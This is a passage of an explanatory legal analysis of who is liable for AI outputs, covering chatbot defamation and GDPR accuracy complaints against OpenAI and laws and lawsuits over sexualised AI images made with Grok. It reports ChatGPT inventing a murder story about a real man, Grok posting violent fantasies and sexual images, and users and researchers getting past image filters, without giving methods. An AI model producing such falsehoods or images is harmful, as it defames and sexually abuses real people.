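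The reasons for holding Google responsible apply at least as well to a chatbot. ChatGPT also writes in its own words, its developer controls it, and its answers are even less like a list of links. But users have more influence over what a chatbot writes. In the Munich case, Google itself had suggested the damaging search term. If a user deliberately asks a chatbot for a false statement about someone, a German court might well treat the company differently.

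Private chats also make evidence harder to get. Campact discovered the claim because the exchange was publicly visible on X, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant has no reason to show her the answer. If she asks about herself and gets a false accusation, nobody else has read it yet. German law allows an injunction against harm that someone has good reason to fear, so she could argue that other people will get the same answer. She would need evidence, such as repeated tests, and the company could respond that the answer was a rare accident.

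Because her case concerns an individual, a court would also have to decide how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and national law apply together. The GDPR generally takes precedence over national law, but the Munich judges could set it aside because it protects only human beings.

### The GDPR's rule on accuracy

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company has to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what it uses the data for. Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. Article 17 lets them have data erased in certain circumstances, with exceptions that include freedom of expression. A company normally has a month to answer a request. The UK kept the same accuracy rule after it left the EU.

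These rights cover much more than defamation. They apply to errors that don't harm anyone's reputation, such as a wrong date of birth, and to errors that no one else has read.

The accuracy rule is harder to apply to a language model. A company could argue that its chatbot produces likely text and is not a register of facts, but that argument is weak for a product that people use to look things up, because the rule depends on how the company uses the data. Deciding what the company has to correct is more difficult. It can stop a false answer with a filter or a web search, but correcting one fact inside the model is technically hard. A reliable filter may be enough if the law covers only the answers, but not if it also covers whatever in the model produces them, because the filter leaves the inaccurate data in place.

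### noyb's complaints against OpenAI

The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested the accuracy rule twice. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority about a wrong date of birth. OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but could not correct the information, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, 2025). None of this had happened. Holmen said he was most afraid that someone could read the answer and believe it.

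noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025, argues that the answer broke the accuracy rule. The group wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model so that it no longer produces inaccurate results. One of its lawyers told TechCrunch that a small notice about possible mistakes clearly isn't enough. The Munich judges took a similar view of AI Overviews.

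ChatGPT no longer gives that answer about Holmen, and noyb attributes this to ChatGPT's ability to search the web. The change probably removes most of the immediate danger, but the underlying model may be unchanged, so ChatGPT could still produce the story if it answered without searching.

On 24 November 2026, a year and eight months after the complaint, noyb still listed the case as pending, and the latest entry in its record dated from June 2025. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has taken over as lead authority because a company with a base in an EU country deals mainly with that country's authority, and OpenAI set up an Irish company in February 2024. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) suggests that this change may have absorbed or frozen several national investigations, including a Polish one prompted by a security researcher about whom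 ChatGPT had invented biographical details.

The same article describes the only final GDPR decision about ChatGPT's launch, a €15 million fine that Italy's authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024. According to the article, the fine concerned OpenAI's legal basis for using personal data, its information for users, its handling of a data breach and its lack of age checks, so it did not settle the question of false statements. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, without immediately publishing its reasons. No other European authority had issued a decision by then, so noyb's complaint about the date of birth was presumably still open.

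Regulators have had more success with pressure than with fines. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and introduced age checks. These changes help users in general, but they don't correct false statements about a particular person, such as a false murder story about one man.

The civil courts have been much faster. Campact got its injunction within seven weeks of Grok's post, and the Munich publisher got one about four months after the first search. But a court case usually requires a lawyer, and the losing side pays most of the costs, whereas a complaint to a data protection authority is free.

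## Who is answerable in law for sexualised AI images of real people?

Defamation law depends on a false claim, so it often doesn't fit a fake nude that nobody believes is real. Legislators in the United States, Britain and the European Union have instead written rules for sexual images. Some apply to the person who makes or shares an image, and others to the platform that spreads it. The newest apply to the company that supplies the AI tool, and courts have hardly begun to interpret them.

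### The person who makes or shares the image

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, made it a US federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate images online, whether real or AI-made. If the image is a fake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person depicted did not consent and that the publisher meant to harm them or did harm them. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child. Threatening to publish a fake of an adult carries up to 18 months.

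The Act does not punish someone for making a picture. A man who asks an image editor to put his colleague in lingerie does not commit this offence if he keeps the result on his phone. He probably doesn't commit it by posting the picture either, because the Act covers only images that show uncovered intimate body parts or sexual acts. The fake must also be realistic enough that a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic picture. Many American states have their own laws, and some go further.

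English law can apply to him earlier. The Online Safety Act 2023 created offences of sharing intimate images without consent and threatening to share them, according to Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026). The basic sharing offence does not require intent to cause distress. Since February 2026 it has also been a crime in England and Wales to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The law treats a person wearing only underwear as in an intimate state, so the man could be guilty of creating the lingerie picture even if he never shows it to anyone. It is less clear whether a bikini picture would count, because the law mentions underwear but not swimwear.

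An offence of creating sexualised images is hard to enforce against someone who keeps them to himself, because the person depicted doesn't know they exist. It is more useful once police have his phone or an AI company has reported him, because prosecutors then don't have to prove that he was the one who shared them.

EU member states mainly set their own criminal law, but a 2024 directive requires them, by June 2027, to make it a crime to produce and then publish sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm.

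Most of the known arrests over Grok concern images of children. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), police have arrested a number of people for making child sexual abuse material with it, some after X reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. In a court filing in July, xAI counted 73,604 reports to NCMEC so far in 2026 and at least 244 resulting arrests, or about one arrest for every 300 reports. Some of those reports may still lead to arrests. But prosecutors could already charge people over sexual images of children before the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the law protects adults. Federal prosecutors believed the first conviction under the Act came in 2026, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty to publishing digital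 forgeries, along with cyberstalking and an offence involving obscene images of children.

A conviction may bring the victim no money. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let people sue anyone who knowingly shares or solicits a sexual deepfake of them, or makes one intending to share it. A victim could claim $150,000 without proving a specific loss, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The Senate passed an earlier version in 2024, but it expired in the House of Representatives. The Senate passed the current bill by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026 and sent it to the House. A federal law from 2022 already lets people sue over the disclosure of real intimate images, but it is doubtful whether it covers fakes. Even if the bill became law, a victim would have to find out who made the picture, and that person would have to be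 able to pay.

### The platform that spreads it

The removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect on 19 May 2026. A victim or her representative starts the 48-hour removal period by sending a signed request that identifies the image, helps the platform find it, and states in good faith that she did not consent to its publication. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can seek penalties from platforms that don't comply.

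The duty applies mainly to services that offer the public a forum for users' content. X is clearly such a service, but an image generator's own website may not be. A victim might therefore be able to force X to remove a picture but have no such right against the site where someone made it.

Digital-rights groups feared that the two-day deadline would lead platforms to remove lawful material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the Act has no effective safeguard against requests made in bad faith. The Act gives the person who posted a picture no right to contest its removal, and it protects platforms from liability if they remove lawful material in good faith. With so little time to decide, a platform has a strong reason to delete a picture before checking whether it is lawful. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, welcomed the criminal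 offence but opposed the removal rule for similar reasons. Trump added to these fears in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online than he was.

Supporters of the rule reply that it covers only intimate images and that every hour of delay lets more people copy them. The limit to intimate images answers much of the concern about political criticism, since a moderator can see at once that an angry post about a president contains no naked body. It does less to protect lawful sexual material. A moderator can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented, so wrongful removals are likely to fall mostly on adult performers and artists. Congress could reduce that harm by adding a right of appeal after removal, which would not keep the picture online any longer.

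Britain has also enacted a 48-hour rule. Ofcom (2026) said in September that it would consult by the end of the year on changing its codes of practice to reflect the rule. Ofcom's advice on hash matching took effect earlier, and by 30 September the services it covered had to use the technique against intimate images or show that another method worked equally well. Fines for breaking the underlying duties can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

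Ofcom targeted adult sites first. On 26 October it opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it did not name because of the nature of the sites, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). It had also contacted 25 services it considered high-risk. Several were adopting StopNCII's system, while others had blocked visitors from the UK. Blocking UK visitors may keep a site out of trouble with Ofcom, but it does little for a British woman whose picture can still be seen abroad, and in Britain by anyone who disguises their location.

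The EU has no fixed deadline for removing such images, as Shultz and colleagues point out. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must act on reports of illegal content without undue delay, and the largest must also assess and reduce the risks their services create.

### The investigations of X

Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026, while the abuse of Grok was still in the news. It is examining whether X protected people in the UK from illegal images and assessed the risks before it changed its service. Ofcom's October update on intimate images reports no outcome for X.

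The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January over whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. On 3 December, Vergnolle, who has studied X's compliance with the Digital Services Act, still treated the outcome as open. The Commission may take much longer to decide. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for unrelated breaches, such as misleading verification badges, two years after it began investigating them.

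Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In one, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as low risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or closely enough related to it that X had to assess it. The Act also requires an assessment before a platform introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks, so X's possible defence that the photo-editing feature arrived only in late December 2025, after those reports, looks weak. Grok had also been posting on X long before then, and its posts in July included the violent fantasies about Stancil.

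If X never assessed the feature's risks, it will struggle to argue that its precautions were proportionate to them. This part of the case doesn't depend on how many images Grok made or how many people they showed.

X also faces a criminal investigation in France. Paris prosecutors searched its offices there in February 2026 as part of an inquiry that includes sexual deepfakes.

### What the EU bans

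Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, introduced the ban and gave companies until December to adapt.

A company breaks the ban if it supplies a system intended for making such material. Under the wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a company that supplies a general-purpose generator also breaks the ban if the system lacks adequate safeguards and such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification. A single freak result would not meet this test, though one that testers can get repeatedly might.

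An ordinary image editor therefore remains legal if its safeguards are good enough. The regulation's recitals, explanatory passages that help courts interpret the law, list safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, monitoring for abuse, and acting on reports. The safeguards must match the state of the art, withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them, and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. If someone does get around them, the company must take reasonable steps to fix the problem.

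Grok's website, which still produced graphic sexual images of real people in January, would have been hard to defend under this test. Google's and OpenAI's newer image models, whose nudity filters researchers got past in October, are less clear-cut, because an imperfect filter doesn't automatically break the rule. A company that knew about a simple trick and did nothing about it for months would have a much weaker defence. The standard should also rise over time, because one company's improvement changes what counts as the state of the art for the others.

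The European Commission published draft guidelines on the bans on 2 December and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The final version will matter most to companies whose filters usually, but not always, work. The guidelines will not bind judges, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret "adequate".

A tool intended for intimate images can be lawful, for example when adult performers use it on pictures of themselves. Its provider needs a reliable way to obtain and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A checkbox where the user declares that this person agreed would hardly meet that standard.

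### Which pictures the laws cover

The EU ban covers images that show exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Its recitals expressly exclude partly nude images that show neither, so the ban is narrower than one might expect from the public argument about Grok. The table compares it with the American and English offences for images of an adult who has not consented.

| Picture | TAKE IT DOWN Act | England and Wales | EU ban on AI systems |
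|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic nude | Covers publishing and threats | Covers making, sharing and threats | Covers the system that makes it |
| Realistic picture in underwear | Usually outside | Covers making, sharing and threats | Usually outside |
| Realistic picture in a bikini | Usually outside | Uncertain | Usually outside |
| Obvious cartoon nude | Outside | Probably outside | Outside |

The EU definition includes exposed buttocks, so some pictures of people in very small bikinis would qualify. But most of the pictures that made Grok notorious put women in swimwear or revealing outfits, and a generator that makes only those could remain legal in the EU. X's rule of January 2026, which names bikinis, is stricter on this point than the new law.

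The ban also does not cover edits that don't make an existing picture more explicit, such as changing the background or adding a heading. If a man uses AI to put an insulting caption on a real nude of his former partner, that use does not bring the tool under the ban, although he may commit a crime when he shares the result.

A separate rule, with a grace period that ended the same day, requires generators to mark their output as AI-made in a form software can read, but the mark does not make a non-consensual nude lawful.

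### Open models and individual users

Open-weight models are harder to regulate because the developer cannot control the copies. In *Addition to the AI Act*, an April policy brief for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported a ban but wanted legislators to protect legitimate uses and define liability carefully. In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, Köver (2026) reports AlgorithmWatch's warning that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would hold back research and help the largest companies. Under the final rules, she writes, someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards is responsible for the altered version as if it were a new system.

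That division seems fair when there are safeguards to remove. It is less clear what happens when a developer releases a model with almost none. The unaltered downloadable version of Qwen blocked no edits in Yang and colleagues' tests. Its developer could argue that a company can't monitor software on other people's computers. The recitals take into account how a company releases its system, but they also list data cleaning and refusal training, which a developer can do before release.

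The ban on use applies only to "deployers", a term that in the AI Act excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A man who uses AI to make a nude image of a colleague for his own amusement therefore doesn't break the Act, and his conduct is left to national criminal law. A business breaks the Act if it uses a system to make such material, but not if it uses a poorly protected image editor for ordinary product photos.

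### Fines, complaints and enforcement

Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky explains that the higher limit applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000. The lower limit makes sense for an honest start-up that misjudged its filters. For a business that exists to break the law, an order taking its product off the market would matter more than a fine, but authorities first have to find the owner.

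Individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. A woman who knows which tool made a picture of her, but not who used it, could therefore still complain about the tool.

National authorities will handle many of the cases. Germany's telecommunications regulator has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work, Köver reports. But in late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

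The Commission is responsible for Grok because the new regulation puts it in charge of AI systems built into very large platforms and of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For systems on these platforms, the Commission is supposed to begin with the platform's risk assessments under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle found no mention of Grok in X's assessments.

The Commission also used its existing powers on the first day to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent nudification apps from spreading through their services. These are only requests for information, but the recipients are far easier to find than an anonymous operator abroad. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend the ban to gateway sites.

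Some critics think the EU legislated badly or unnecessarily. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, accepts that the ban responds to real harms but says that legislators rushed it and bypassed the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more law or just needs to enforce what it has. Her point applies well to Grok, since the Commission already had a case open against X, but less well to nudification sites that are too small to fall under the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act.

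### Britain's ban on nudification tools

Britain has also banned nudification tools. In May 2026 Ofcom described the ban as part of new legislation, alongside the 48-hour removal rule. The government's plans, announced in January, targeted tools designed to create non-consensual intimate images. A ban defined this way works for apps that advertise undressing, but it would probably miss a general-purpose editor like Grok and the many face-swap apps that produce nudes without advertising it. The EU's second test, which considers what a system foreseeably does, was written for such products.

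### Virginia and Oregon against Grok's owners

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU ban, so state governments have turned to consumer protection law. Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits on 23 November 2026, as Rankin (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Both suits are against SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies formerly called xAI. Popular AI compares the claims in the two suits.

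| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Richmond Circuit Court | Multnomah County Circuit Court |
| Misleading assurances about safety | Yes | Yes |
| Silence about problems | The companies intentionally concealed risks | They failed to disclose known, significant defects |
| Offering the tool without adequate safeguards | No separate claim | An unlawful practice in itself |
| What the state wants | An order to stop, restitution for consumers, return of gains | A permanent injunction, return of gains, penalties |
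| Maximum penalty per wilful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |

The claim that both states make is the easier one to prove, because a court can compare what the companies promised with what Grok did without deciding how safe an image editor should be. The claim also concerns the companies' own statements, which may help the states avoid a Section 230 defence. But it would not work against a company that had made no such promises.

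Oregon's additional claim would cover such a company. A court deciding that claim would have to work out which safeguards are adequate, much as European authorities now must. The refusals of ChatGPT and Gemini in Reuters' tests would be useful evidence that better protection was feasible.

xAI's marketing could help either side. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", according to Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, and both states point to the "Spicy" mode. Such advertising makes it harder for the companies to present the abuse as an accident. It may also make it harder for the states to show that consumers expected a cautious product. The women whose photos users altered are in a different position from those who chose to use Grok, because they may have seen X's safety promises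 but not the advertisements.

The size of any penalty depends on how the courts count violations. Oregon wants each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic counted as a separate violation. If a court found 1,000 wilful violations, the maximum would be $25 million in Oregon and $2.5 million in Virginia. An injunction could matter more to the people in the pictures, because it could require changes to the product.

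US officials had already acted before this. Thirty-five attorneys general wrote to xAI in January, according to *AG Chronicles* (2026). They acknowledged that other AI services had similar problems and that users were also partly to blame, but thought Grok deserved special attention because it made such images so easy to produce and publish. The City of Baltimore (2026) sued under its own consumer protection ordinance on 24 March. California announced an investigation in January, but Barmann had seen no update by late November.

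### The victims' own suits

Consumer protection cases don't necessarily compensate the people pictured, and some of those people have filed their own lawsuits. Barmann reports that three Tennessee teenagers filed a class action against xAI in March 2026. Their complaint concerns other companies' apps that ran on Grok. If they succeed, a developer could be answerable for what its business customers do with its model, as well as for its own app.

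A plaintiff from Wyoming says that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photo of her taken when she was 11. According to Techdirt's summary, she alleges that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. She also alleges that xAI's report to NCMEC included only the original photo, and that the company did not respond when police asked for the generated images and his IP address, which would have helped them identify him. Like Jane Doe's case against OpenAI, these allegations about xAI's response concern what a company did once it had specific information about one person, and they don't depend on how well Grok's filters worked.

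Another proposed class action in California alleges that xAI reuses abusive output to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the plaintiff proved this, xAI could no longer say it only made a tool that others misused. The company also faces a claim in the High Court in London over whether a developer is responsible for what its users make, according to Stanciuc's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026).

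If a victim has an account with the company behind the AI system, the company may use its terms of service against her. The writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over sexualised images that Grok had made of her. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, arguing that she had agreed in its terms of service to bring any claim there. People who have never signed up to X or Grok have not agreed to those terms.

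### xAI's suit against a user

xAI's position is that responsibility belongs to the person who writes the prompt. It told the Associated Press that people who try to make such material commit a serious crime and should be prosecuted "to the fullest extent of the law". Its terms forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons", and it says that it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 by July.

That month the company took this argument to court, suing a South Carolina man in federal court in Texas. It alleged that he had engineered prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards and make child sexual abuse material. Police had already arrested him on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Stanciuc says the case is apparently the first an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output.

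xAI wants damages and a permanent court order against him. It also relies on an indemnity clause, a term under which a user agrees to cover the company's costs if his conduct gets it sued. On that basis, it argues that he should pay for the lawsuits that his victims bring against xAI. Techdirt finds this hard to accept from a company whose owner had joined in the bikini trend and laughed about it.

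xAI is right that someone who deliberately makes abuse material is responsible for it, but a court can hold both the user and the supplier liable for the same harm. The indemnity clause doesn't change this, because it is an agreement between xAI and its customer about who pays in the end, and the people in the pictures were not part of it. If a court ordered xAI to compensate them, xAI would have to pay and then try to recover the money from a customer who probably doesn't have it.
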